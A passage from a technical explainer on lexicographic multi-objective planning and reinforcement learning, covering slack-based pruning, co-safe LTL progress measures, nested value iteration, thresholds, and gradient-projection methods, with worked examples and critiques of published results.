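With zero slack, there is no loss to divide between decisions, so the local and total limits are equivalent and pruning finds an optimal deterministic policy. Pruning solves each of its planning problems in polynomial time, so the NP-hardness result no longer applies.

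The assumption about improper policies is still necessary, and numerical precision matters more when there is no slack. LRTDP and LAO* stop slightly short of the exact optimum. Underestimating the first cost by 0.01 uses up only a tenth of a slack of 0.1, but with no slack it leaves the second problem without a solution, as rounding did in the robot's linear program.

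## What if the first objective is the probability of finishing a task?

Suppose a robot is one step from its goal. It can move to the goal, which always succeeds and has a cost of 1, or wait, which leaves it in place and has a cost of 0. The planner ranks the probability of reaching the goal first and the expected cost second.

The highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is 1. Going has a Q-value of 1, and so does waiting, because the robot can still go on the next step. Pruning therefore keeps both actions. The planner then minimises cost. Waiting forever costs 0 and going costs 1, so the robot waits forever and never reaches the goal, even though reaching it was the most important objective.

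### The missing assumption

The proof of pruning relies on discounting to shrink a leftover term to zero. A success probability has no discounting, so a success on the thousandth step counts as much as one on the first. If $P^*(s)$ is the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from state $s$, the leftover term stays in the formula:

$$P^*(s_0) - P^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g_1(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[P^*(s_T)\,\mathbf{1}_T\right].$$

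Here $\mathbf{1}_T$ is 1 if the robot has not reached the goal by step $T$, and 0 otherwise. The last term is the chance of success that the robot always has but never uses. For the waiting robot, every gap is zero but this term is 1, so the shortfall is 1.

The term vanishes if the policy eventually reaches, with probability one, either the goal or a state from which the goal is unreachable. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* uses the same condition in its proofs about reaching targets. A discount factor would also remove the term but would change the objective. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a safe route of four steps scores $0.9^3 = 0.729$, while a single risky step that succeeds 75% of the time scores $0.75$ and is therefore preferred.

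The Bellman equation can also have many solutions. Suppose going succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise breaks the robot. The equation at the start is $P = \max(P,\ 0.7)$, which every number from 0.7 to 1 satisfies. The true probability is the smallest solution, and value iteration finds it when started from zero. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives a version that works from any starting guess. Whenever the values stop changing, it checks the actions that look best for traps and, if the values are wrong, changes them and continues.

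The second objective, expected cost, also has a problem, because free waiting violates the usual assumption that improper policies have infinite cost. Giving each wait a positive cost would restore that assumption, but the fragile robot would still have no proper policy. If cost keeps accumulating after the robot breaks, every policy that risks going has infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't distinguish good ways of trying from bad ones.

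Kolobov and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which the goal is unreachable. For problems where dead ends are unavoidable and intolerable, such as planning an ascent of Everest, they propose maximising the probability of success and then choosing the lowest-cost policy among those that achieve the maximum. When failure is less serious, they assign a finite penalty to dead ends. For example, a traveller going to a concert might risk a cheap flight with a tight connection instead of hiring a jet, because missing the concert would waste only the ticket.

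A simple penalty can give a state with a slim chance of success a higher cost than a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up and incur the penalty whenever the cost of continuing would be at least as high. They also show that a high enough penalty produces a policy that is optimal for the ranked problem, much as a large enough weight does for discounted rewards.

### Turning a task into a state

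When a task has several parts, a robot that cannot finish all of them can still do some. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes (2015), in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, consider a robot that must check every office in a building. If one door is closed, the full task is impossible, but the robot should still check the other offices.

They describe tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its main operator here is $U$, for "until". Suppose a robot must visit the kitchen and the office, in either order, and keep off the fire exit until it has done both:

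$$(\neg\text{exit}\ U\ \text{kitchen}) \wedge (\neg\text{exit}\ U\ \text{office}).$$

This formula is co-safe, which means every successful run succeeds after finitely many steps, whatever happens later. "Never enter the fire exit" is not co-safe, because no finite run can establish it.

A finite automaton can track any co-safe task. For this task, it needs five states: neither room visited, only the kitchen visited, only the office visited, task complete, and task failed. It starts in the first state and changes state whenever the robot enters a relevant location.

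The planner combines the automaton with the MDP. A state of the resulting product MDP is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the state of the robot and building and $q$ is the state of the automaton. Including $q$ lets the planner track whether the robot has already visited the kitchen, which can't be determined from the robot's location alone. A policy for the product needs no further memory, and the task is complete when the product reaches a state in which $q$ is "complete".

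### How much progress has the robot made?

Lacerda and colleagues measure how far each automaton state is from completion. Let $|\delta_{q,q'}|$ be the number of combinations of true and false statements that move the automaton from $q$ to $q'$. The distance is 0 when the task is complete and otherwise

$$d(q) = \min_{q'}\left\{d(q') + \frac{1}{|\delta_{q,q'}|}\right\}.$$

If no path leads to completion, the distance is the number of automaton states. The idea is that a move should be easier to make if more combinations can trigger it.

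The example has three statements (the robot is in the kitchen, in the office, or at the exit), which give eight combinations of true and false. Once the robot has visited the kitchen, the four combinations that include the office complete the task, so the distance is ¼. At the start, two combinations complete the task immediately, so the distance is ½. Both are impossible because they put the robot in the kitchen and the office at once, but they still count because the automaton contains no map of the building.

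Progress is the reduction in distance:

$$p(q,q') = \max\{0,\ d(q) - d(q')\},$$

provided the automaton cannot return from $q'$ to $q$. If it can, the progress is zero, so the robot cannot collect the same reward repeatedly by going in circles.

In a later journal article, *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (2019), Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues replace $1/|\delta_{q,q'}|$ with $\log_2(2^n/|\delta_{q,q'}|)$, where $n$ is the number of statements. In the example, the distance becomes 2 at the start and 1 after the first room, matching the number of rooms left. They call the new measure qualitatively equivalent to the old one because it puts the states in the same order.

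However, the planner maximises expected progress, which depends on the size of each step as well as the order. With three rooms to visit, the old distances after zero, one, two and three visits are ½, ¼, ⅛ and 0, while the new ones are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose one room is locked, and the robot can either visit one of the others for certain or take a route that reaches both with probability 0.6 and neither otherwise. Under the old measure, expected progress is 0.25 for the certain visit and 0.225 for the gamble. Under the new one, the values are 1 and 1.2, so the robot takes the gamble. A designer should therefore check that the progress values reflect what partial completion is worth.

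### Three objectives on a trimmed model

Lacerda and colleagues rank three objectives:

1. the probability of completing the task
2. the expected total progress
3. the expected cost until no more progress is possible.

The second objective, progress, matters when the task becomes impossible. Every policy then has a success probability of zero, so without this objective the robot would have no reason to check the remaining offices. Progress cannot come first, because a policy that always nearly finishes could then rank above one that sometimes finishes.

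The planner trims the product so that costs stop accumulating after failure. It keeps only the states from which the robot can still make progress and their immediate successors. The run ends when the robot reaches a successor from which it can make no more progress. For example, a robot that has found every remaining door closed reaches such a state and incurs no further cost.

Trimming deals with dead ends but not with free waiting. Lacerda and colleagues argue that costs converge because every infinite run eventually reaches a state where no more progress is possible. The waiting robot is a counterexample, since progress remains possible however long it waits. Trimming therefore keeps its starting state and the option to wait there.

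### Solving in sequence or all at once

The first method solved one constrained problem per objective, like the sequence in the previous section but with no slack. It handles the waiting example correctly because the limit applies to the policy's actual probability of success. Waiting forever succeeds with probability 0, so the limit excludes it.

The method was slow, however, so the same team introduced nested value iteration in *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*. It keeps one table of values for each objective and updates all three together:

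1. Set the success probability to 1 in completed states and 0 elsewhere. Set progress to 0 everywhere. Set the cost to 0 in final states and infinity elsewhere.
2. For each action in each state that is not final, calculate the success probability, progress and cost from the current tables.
3. If the action has a higher success probability than the stored one, store all three of its values and record the action.
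4. If the success probabilities are equal, do the same for higher progress. If progress is equal too, do it for lower cost.
5. Repeat until the tables stop changing.

In the waiting example, reaching the goal counts as one unit of progress. The planner makes the following calculations for the starting state.

| Calculation | Success | Progress | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0 | 0 | ∞ | – |
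| First sweep, wait | 0 | 0 | ∞ | No change |
| First sweep, go | 1 | 1 | 1 | Record "go" |
| Second sweep, wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie, no change |
| Second sweep, go | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie, no change |

The robot goes to the goal. The value of waiting is the table's current entry for the starting state, so it can equal the value of going but never exceed it. Checking the actions in the other order gives the same result.

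Longer loops of free actions cannot trap the robot either, at least in exact arithmetic. If the recorded actions kept the robot in such a loop forever, every state in the loop would have the same final values. The first state to reach those values would have had to get them from another state in the loop that already had them, which is impossible.

This protection comes from the starting values and from replacing an action only when another is strictly better. A planner that first found the success probabilities, pruned, and then started the costs at zero would keep the cost of waiting at zero. A planner that used the right final values but chose again among tied actions could also choose to wait. Lacerda and colleagues do not rely on these details. The paper that introduced the algorithm assumes every action has a positive cost. The 2019 article allows zero costs but, before planning starts,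 removes zero-cost loops that do not complete the task.

The test for equality causes a different problem. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by taking a lift, at cost 10, or by walking to a door, at cost 1, and trying it until it opens. Each attempt has cost 1 and succeeds with probability ½. Both options succeed with probability one, and the door has an expected total cost of only 3. But after $n$ sweeps, the door's success probability in the table is $1 - 2^{-n}$. In exact arithmetic this never equals 1, so the planner always chooses the lift. As with pruning, the comparison needs a tolerance. The 2019 robot model avoids many such cases because it assumes the robot cannot retry a failed action.

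### Offices and deliveries

Lacerda and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated six-room building. The robot had to visit three rooms while avoiding a location by a fire exit, and each door was open with probability 0.9. The MDP had 10,206 states and the trimmed product had 21,222.

The resulting policy completes the task with probability 0.729, which is the probability that all three doors are open. The robot takes a detour because the direct route has a 20% chance of leading it to the forbidden location. If the robot finds a closed door, it continues to the nearest unvisited room.

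Solving the objectives in sequence took about 1 second for the first, 305 seconds for the second and 227 seconds for the third, or about nine minutes in total. Nested value iteration took about ten seconds. Most of the nine minutes was spent on the two constrained problems, which nested value iteration replaces with simple comparisons.

A poster by Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, with the same title as the 2019 article, compares nested value iteration with ordinary value iteration that maximises only the probability of success.

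| Offices | MDP states | Product states | Nested | Probability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,206 | 33,129 | 3.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| 8 | 120,285 | 393,984 | 27 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 10 | 1,338,444 | 4,408,263 | 7.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The two extra objectives increase the solution time by between a quarter and two thirds. The size of the model affects solution time far more. Each new door roughly triples the number of states, because the robot may have found it open, found it closed, or not checked it yet.

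The 2019 article also compares the method with weighted skipping, which lets the robot ignore parts of a task for a penalty set by the designer. Weighted skipping can express trade-offs that a fixed ranking cannot, such as crossing a forbidden area to reach an important room. But the model must include every possible combination of skips, and the implementation ran out of memory with eight rooms.

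The team used the planner on real robots for more than eight months in total, in settings including offices and a care home. In one task, a robot carried objects between people at an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. The map had 94 locations over more than 2,000 square metres and four doors that someone had to hold open. The product had 16,672 states, and building the model, solving it and preparing the policy for the robot together took less than seven seconds.

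The delivery formula counts the task as a success if the recipient takes the object, the sender takes it back, or the sender never hands it over, provided the robot then moves to a suitable waiting place. A high probability of success therefore does not imply a high probability of delivery. The article gives the planning time for this task but not how often deliveries succeeded or how well the predicted probabilities matched the results.

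### Should failed runs count towards the cost?

The third objective averages cost over successful and failed runs, so a policy can improve its score by failing sooner. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, and each succeeds half the time. The first takes ten minutes whether the robot succeeds or fails. The second takes 14 minutes when it succeeds and two minutes when it fails, for an average of eight minutes. Lacerda and colleagues' ranking selects the second route, although the first is faster when the robot succeeds.

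To show this, they calculate separate averages for successful and failed runs after finding the policy. In the 2015 office example, the expected time is 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 minutes for successful runs and 6.42 minutes for failed ones. Failed runs are shorter because closed doors leave the robot with fewer rooms to visit.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues optimise the time of successful runs directly. They first remove every action that is not optimal for the probability of reaching the target, and every state from which the target is unreachable. They then change the remaining transition probabilities to

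$$T'(s,a,s') = T(s,a,s')\,\frac{P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}.$$

This gives more weight to next states from which success is more likely. Suppose the maximum probability of success is 0.6 in the current state, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where it is 0.9 or one where it is 0.3. The new probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, which are the probabilities of moving to each state given that the robot eventually succeeds.

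When the fractions are multiplied along a path to the target, they cancel except for the first denominator, $P^*(s_0)$, and the last numerator, which is 1. The path's new probability is therefore its old probability divided by $P^*(s_0)$. For a policy that achieves the best probability of success, the expected number of steps in the new model equals the expected number in the original model given that the policy reaches the target.

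Lacerda and colleagues use the same reweighting to calculate their separate averages, but only after choosing a policy. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues can apply it before choosing one because every policy they consider has the same success probability, $P^*(s)$, from each state $s$ it can reach.

Their pruning also keeps the waiting action. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues note that it is unclear how to represent exactly the set of policies that maximise the probability of success. Waiting a million steps and then going is optimal, while waiting forever is not, and no rule about which actions to allow in each state can permit the first and exclude the second. The second stage resolves this because every step counts as 1. In the new model, policies that maximise the original probability reach the target with probability one, while all others have an infinite expected number of steps. The same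 argument works for any positive costs, but it would fail if waiting had zero cost.

Pruning is exact for safety objectives, which minimise the probability of ever entering a bad state. Here the leftover term lowers a policy's total risk. A policy with no gaps cannot have a lower risk than the optimum, so its leftover term must be zero. For example, a robot that waits forever in a safe place has fully achieved the objective. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues use this exactness to maximise the average reward per step of safe runs, among the policies that are most likely to stay safe.

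They tested the method for reaching a target on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which a robot slides around an icy grid with holes. They generated 100 random ten-by-ten grids and compared their policies with those from Storm, a widely used tool for verifying probabilistic models. Storm's policies maximised only the probability of success. The table gives results for four of the grids.

| Probability of success | Steps given success, their method | Steps given success, Storm |
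|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 76.48 | 76.48 |
| 0.52 | 299.75 | 629.16 |
| 1.00 | 7.71 | 137.56 |
| 0.91 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 |

Storm's policies took at least ten times as many steps in 69% of the grids, and at least 1,000 times as many in 23%. Storm was not set to minimize steps, so these results don't compare two lexicographic methods. But they show how much the second objective can matter when the first is a probability. A robot on open ice can wander almost at random without reducing its chance of eventual success.

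### When the worst single step matters

Positive costs prevent endless waiting only if they are summed. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) consider tasks where the main concern is the most dangerous step of a run, such as passing through the tightest gap. Their planner can minimise the expected value of the largest single cost first and the expected total of another cost second.

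The ordinary Bellman equation does not work for the expected largest cost. Suppose a step costs 5 and the largest later cost is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The largest cost overall is then 5 or 10, with an average of 7.5. Taking the larger of 5 and the average later cost, also 5, would give 5.

The best action can also depend on the past. Suppose the robot must choose between a step that costs 6 and one that is equally likely to cost 0 or 10. If its largest cost so far is 0, the expected largest cost is 6 with the certain step and 5 with the gamble, so it should gamble. If its largest cost so far is 6, the expected largest cost is 6 with the certain step and 8 with the gamble, so it should take the certain step.

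Zhang and colleagues therefore add the largest cost so far, $\lambda$, to the state:

$$J(s,\lambda) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,J\big(s',\ \max\{\lambda,\ c(s,a,s')\}\big), \qquad J(\text{goal},\lambda) = \lambda.$$

In a finite model, $\lambda$ is either zero or equal to one of the step costs, so the augmented state space is still finite. The planner must also keep $\lambda$ when it optimises the summed cost, because the actions that remain after the first stage can depend on $\lambda$.

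The waiting problem returns even though every step has a positive cost. If the robot has already taken a step with cost 20 and needs one with cost 30 to reach the goal, it can keep taking steps with cost 20 forever without increasing its largest cost. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps and adding a large penalty if the robot doesn't finish in time. They then prune actions for each objective in turn, keeping all those within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best.

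They say the resulting policy completes the task with probability one, but a finite penalty for failure cannot ensure this. With the 200-step limit and penalty of one million used in their first test, a planner would accept an extra 0.00005 probability of failure to reduce the largest cost from 90 to 30, because the failures add only 50 to the expected cost, less than the 60 saved. When the robot can slip, there may be no policy that always finishes within the limit. And because each decision may lose up to $\varepsilon$, the loss on the first objective could reach $200\varepsilon$ over a full run.

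In that test, the robot had to cross a grid through one of two gateways, with costs of 90 and 30, while all other steps cost 20. It chose the lower-cost gateway. In the published run it entered that gateway five times, although slips may explain some of the repeats. Once it had incurred the cost of 30, entering again did not worsen its result on this objective. A second test ranked a summed cost below the largest cost and added a task with several locations to visit in order. The robot again used the lower-cost gateway. Zhang and colleagues illustrate each test with a single run and do not report failure rates or planning times.

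## What more must be assumed when the model has to be learned?

The planners described so far are given the transition probabilities and the costs. A reinforcement learning agent is given neither, and estimates Q-values from the rewards it receives. These estimates are noisy, and the noise breaks the exact ties that pruning relies on.

At the field robot's base, going to the pond and going to the ridge are both worth exactly 2 samples. Suppose each learned Q-value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and training ends with 2.03 for the pond and 1.98 for the ridge. Strict pruning then removes the ridge, just as it did when rounding broke the tie. Whichever action has the higher estimate, it is the only one left when the agent considers photographs, so the second objective has no effect.

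A tolerance of 0.2 largely fixes this. Both tied actions survive in about 99.5% of training runs, while staying at the pond, which is one sample worse, almost never does. However, an action that is truly 0.1 worse also survives about 92% of the time.

A planner can reduce its errors by computing for longer, but a learner needs more experience. Halving the noise takes about four times as many samples. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) studies ranked objectives in problems with a single state. For one objective, it lists a known lower bound on the number of samples needed to identify the best action, which grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap to a worse action. Ruling out an action that is worse by 0.01 therefore takes about 100 times as many samples as ruling out one that is worse by 0.1, and no finite number of samples can confirm that a gap is exactly zero.

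### Counting an objective only up to a level

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately create ties between policies. Their example is a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If it eats from one plate, someone may steal the other, and a donkey that cares too much about theft never moves and starves. They rank food first but count it only up to the amount needed to survive. All policies that keep the donkey alive then tie on food, and the one that loses the fewest plates is chosen.

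To learn such values step by step, they apply the cap $\tau$ inside the Bellman equation:

$$\hat Q_1(s,a) = \min\Big\{\tau,\ R_1(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\max_{a'}\hat Q_1(s',a')\Big\}.$$

Capping can underestimate a policy's value. Suppose there is no discounting, the cap is 10, and an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or one worth 20. The action's expected value is 10, which reaches the cap, but capping each state's value before averaging gives (0 + 10)/2 = 5. According to a 2004 revision of the paper, the capped values are only a lower bound, so the method may miss optimal policies.

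A threshold, unlike slack, does not depend on what is achievable. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a threshold, "I need to get there in 30 minutes", with a slack that allows 20% more than the fastest possible time. Suppose the commuter from the first section must commit to one route. A threshold of 42 minutes and a slack of 12 minutes both select the ring road, which takes 40 minutes and is less tiring than the 30-minute town route. If roadworks add 15 minutes to every route, the slack still selects the ring road. But no route now meets the threshold, so the thresholded ordering selects the town route, which is the fastest.

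A constrained MDP would have no solution in that case, so the fallback is useful, but the designer still has to choose the threshold. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching agents to follow norms, gives pseudocode with the same fallback and calls this choice "somewhat arbitrary".

Gábor and colleagues argue that learning converges one objective at a time. The values for the first objective settle, then the set of actions that are best for it, then the values for the second objective. But the set can settle on the wrong actions, as happens when value iteration started from zero breaks the robot's tie between the pond and the ridge. A cap helps only if the values of both tied actions stay above it despite the error.

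They tested their approach on noughts and crosses, ranking the result of the game first and a quick finish second. Against opponents that played at least partly at random, the learner avoided losing in 96–100% of the final positions it could reach, compared with 74–76% for a learner that considered only the result. But the gain came mainly from exploration, because the second objective made untried moves look attractive. The simpler learner did about as well once it also explored.

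### Learning with a tolerance

Skalse and colleagues keep a table of Q-values for each reward and apply a tolerance $\tau$ whenever they compare actions. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, their lexicographic Q-learning moves each estimate part of the way towards a new target:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big).$$

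Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\Delta_i(s')$ contains the actions within $\tau$ of the best for every higher-ranked reward. The agent usually picks an action that remains after all the comparisons, and occasionally picks a random one to explore.

They prove that this converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The sets of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
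- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of two actions.

As printed, the last condition is impossible to meet if any two actions tie, because the smallest difference is then zero. The proof makes sense if the condition refers only to non-zero differences.

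Since the designer rarely knows those differences, Skalse and colleagues also give a guarantee for any tolerance. In the limit, the values of the first and second rewards each fall short of their lexicographic optima by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. Local and total loss are related in the same way in lexicographic value iteration. The guarantee does not extend to the third reward, because a looser tolerance can admit an action that is slightly worse on the first reward and better on the second, and its value on the third could be anything.

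A possible remedy is to let the tolerance shrink to zero, but it must shrink more slowly than the errors. Suppose the error of each estimate after $n$ samples has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. After 10,000 samples, the estimates of two equal values typically differ by about 0.014. A tolerance of $1/n$ would be 0.0001 and would almost always break the tie, while $1/n^{1/4}$ would be 0.1 and would preserve it. Skalse and colleagues expect a slowly shrinking tolerance to work in practice but only conjecture a formal guarantee.

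### Adjusting the policy directly

Comparing Q-values action by action is impractical when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Policy-gradient methods instead represent the policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$, often the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly move them in the direction that most increases the expected return $J(\theta)$. For this setting, Skalse and colleagues treat each lower-ranked reward as a constrained problem:

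$$\max_\theta J_i(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_j(\theta) \ge k_j - \tau \ \text{ for all } j < i,$$

where $k_j$ is the level already reached on objective $j$. Each constraint has a multiplier, which rises while the objective is below its limit and falls while it is above. The agent therefore follows a weighted sum at every moment, but the algorithm adjusts the weights. It trains on all the rewards at once, with slower learning rates for lower-ranked ones, so that the higher-ranked objectives have almost settled from the point of view of those below.

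This version has the same convergence guarantee as the single-reward method it builds on. With a standard actor-critic method, it converges only to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. With a version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, Skalse and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum, but with an error that vanishes only as the neural networks become infinitely wide.

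In random MDPs with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. Skalse and colleagues then ranked safety above performance in three simulated tasks and compared their algorithms with three constrained methods, running each ten times:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The lexicographic methods all learned to stay mostly within the safe region. The value-based one earned the most reward of the safer methods.
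- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** The value-based method was the safest but never earned any reward. The two policy-based methods were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more.
- **Driving through a busy junction.** Every method collided about as often as a car acting at random, yet still learned to reach its destination more often.

Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as a graceful failure. That seems generous for a safety objective, since the cars improved on the lower-ranked goal without making progress on the higher-ranked one. The algorithms also do not guarantee safety during training, when the agent is still exploring.

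### Policies that never reach the goal

Tercan and Prabhu show that thresholds and slack can fail even when the Q-values are exact. In their small maze, a penalised tile lies between the start and the goal. The direct route takes two moves, and a detour around the tile takes four. Reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding penalties second, so the agent should take the detour.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the direct route is worth 90 and the detour 72.9. On the last tile of the detour, entering the goal is worth 100, while bumping into the wall and entering on the next move is worth 90.

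With the capped equation of Gábor and colleagues, only the move into the goal can reach the threshold, because discounting lowers the value of every earlier move. The agent therefore ignores the second objective and crosses the penalised tile. If the agent learns uncapped values and applies a threshold only when choosing actions, the threshold must be at most 72.9 to allow the detour. But bumping into the wall has a value of 90, so it also meets that threshold, and because it incurs no penalty, the agent may do it forever.

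Slack leads to the same dilemma. Allowing the detour requires a slack of at least 90 − 72.9 = 17.1, while ruling out the wall requires a slack below 100 − 90 = 10. Tercan and Prabhu show that a single slack can satisfy both requirements only if the discount factor is below about 0.62.

A longer maze has four barriers with penalties of 5, 4, 4 and 5, each avoidable by a two-move detour. A sensible compromise would avoid only the two barriers with penalties of 5. But because of discounting, the loss from a detour is 17.1 at the last barrier and only 7.4 at the first, so any slack large enough to permit the last detour permits all of them.

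The tiny tolerance used by Skalse and colleagues mostly avoids these problems, but only by staying close to a strict order. A user who wants to give up a meaningful amount of the first objective needs a method that accounts for the whole run.

### Projecting gradients

Tercan and Prabhu therefore use policy gradients, which compare the total return of each run with the threshold. Their method improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then improves the second. If following the second objective's gradient would reduce the first objective, the method projects that gradient onto a direction that is safer for the first.

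The simplest projection removes the part of the lower-ranked gradient that conflicts with the higher-ranked one. If the gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$, it changes $g_2$ to $(0, 1)$. An infinitely small step in that direction leaves the first objective unchanged, but a real step can lower it. For example, suppose the first objective is $-(x^2+y^2)$ and the agent is at $(1, 0)$, where its value is −1. A step of 0.1 at right angles to the gradient lowers the value to −1.01. Tercan and Prabhu tilt the step towards the higher-ranked gradient by an adjustable angle. With a tilt of 5 degrees, a step of the same length raises the value from −1 to about −0.993.

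If the objectives are concave in the parameters, small enough steps provably improve the current objective without reducing earlier ones, until no sufficiently safe direction is left. The return of a neural-network policy is generally not concave in the policy's parameters.

The method can find policies that earlier methods miss, but not reliably. In a maze that thresholded Q-learning could not solve, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In another, where the first objective was to avoid penalties along the way, 7 of 10 runs did. On a third task, which had six objectives, the method found the desired outcome only with a suitable angle, while Q-learning and the simple projection both failed.

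### Doing without thresholds

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, remove the thresholds. At each update, their algorithm picks one of the $M$ objectives at random, with equal probability. If it picks objective $N$, it looks for the direction $d$ closest to that objective's gradient that opposes no higher-ranked gradient:

$$\min_d \|d - g_N\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top} d \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i \le N.$$

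If the only solution is to make no update, the algorithm tries objective $N-1$, and so on up the list. Each update protects only the objectives ranked above its own, so an update for the third objective protects the first two. The random choice also keeps the agent training on the top objectives instead of spending all its time on the last.

With several constraints, fixing one conflict can create another. Qiu and colleagues use Dykstra's algorithm, which projects onto each constraint in turn, keeping track of what each projection removed, until the direction settles. With one goal and two safety constraints, this took 0.93 milliseconds per update, about 20 times faster than the best general-purpose solver they tried. With 100 goals, both took about three seconds.

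Their convergence theorem limits the step size to at most $2g_i^{\top}d/(L_i\|d\|^2)$ for each protected objective, where $L_i$ bounds the curvature. But whenever the projection changes the gradient, the new direction $d$ is at right angles to at least one protected gradient $g_i$, so $g_i^{\top}d = 0$ and the theorem permits only a step of zero. The same weakness led Tercan and Prabhu to tilt their steps.

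In the main tests, an agent on a square map had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten training runs, with the objectives in the same order. The best possible score is 100 for the boundary and 0 for the obstacle.

| Method | One goal | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 / −19 / 714 | 98 / 0 / 631 / 246 |
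| Skalse and colleagues, PPO version | 100 / −20 / 740 | 100 / −10 / 753 / 382 |
| LPPG-RL, no random choice of objective | 100 / −12 / 704 | 98 / 0 / 199 / 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 / 0 / 427 | 96 / 0 / 587 / 459 |

Only the full method completed every subtask by Qiu and colleagues' standard, and it did so again when they swapped the two goals. Without the random choice of objective, the agent neglected the higher-ranked goal. But a strict ranking of these averages would put the full method last in both columns, because it has the lowest score for the boundary. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to leftover exploration noise, which is plausible. Still, the comparison favours their method only because they count a subtask as complete once the agent does it well enough, which is itself a kind of threshold.

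A test with a simulated humanoid raises a similar question. Staying upright ranked first, moving forward second and saving energy third. LPPG-RL scored 108 for moving forward, against 62 for ordinary PPO on a weighted sum, and its energy cost was 16, against 27 for PPO. For staying upright, it scored 543, against 571 for PPO. That difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but LPPG-RL's gains were on the lower-ranked objectives. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower score for staying upright to their agent spending only part of its training on that objective.

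Later methods use similar projections but differ in when they apply them. *ORPG* (2026), tested with two objectives, projects the secondary gradient only when it opposes the primary one, and combines compatible gradients by a different rule. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) removes every component of a lower-ranked gradient that lies along the higher-ranked ones, including components that would help the higher-ranked objectives. With $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (1, 1)$, *ORPG* does not project $g_2$ because the gradients don't conflict, while the second method reduces $g_2$ to $(0, 1)$. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the idea to train a language model from several specialist models. It sends each answer to the specialist for the most important objective on which the answer falls short, then adjusts that specialist's corrections wherever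 they oppose a higher-priority specialist.

### Learning the second objective

In all these methods the designer supplies every reward. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) considers an agent that has an adequate model of its task but does not know which of its actions have harmful side effects. The agent collects feedback, learns a penalty for these side effects, and solves a lexicographic MDP that ranks the task first, with slack, and the penalty second.

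Their example is a vehicle that crosses a grid at a cost of 1 per move at high speed or 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, with a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The vehicle can learn about this in several ways:

- It can ask for the exact penalty of randomly chosen actions, which is informative but often unrealistic.
- It can ask a person to approve or reject actions. Every rejected action then gets the same penalty, so the vehicle cannot tell a mild splash from a severe one.
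- A person can watch it drive and correct unacceptable actions.
- It can compare its own plan with a person's demonstrations and treat every difference as a side effect, even if the person simply preferred another route.
- It can explore and observe the penalties itself, which means causing some of the harm it is trying to avoid.

Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the slack needed to avoid side effects altogether by solving the task twice, once with all actions and once without the harmful ones, and taking the difference in cost. Suppose the best route has ten moves, three of them through puddles, and there is no low-cost detour. Driving fast throughout costs 10 and slowing down for the puddles costs 13, so the slack must be 3. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to set a limit.

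The planner must apply this slack to the total cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, lexicographic value iteration would allow a loss of only 0.15 per decision, which is less than the loss from slowing down once.

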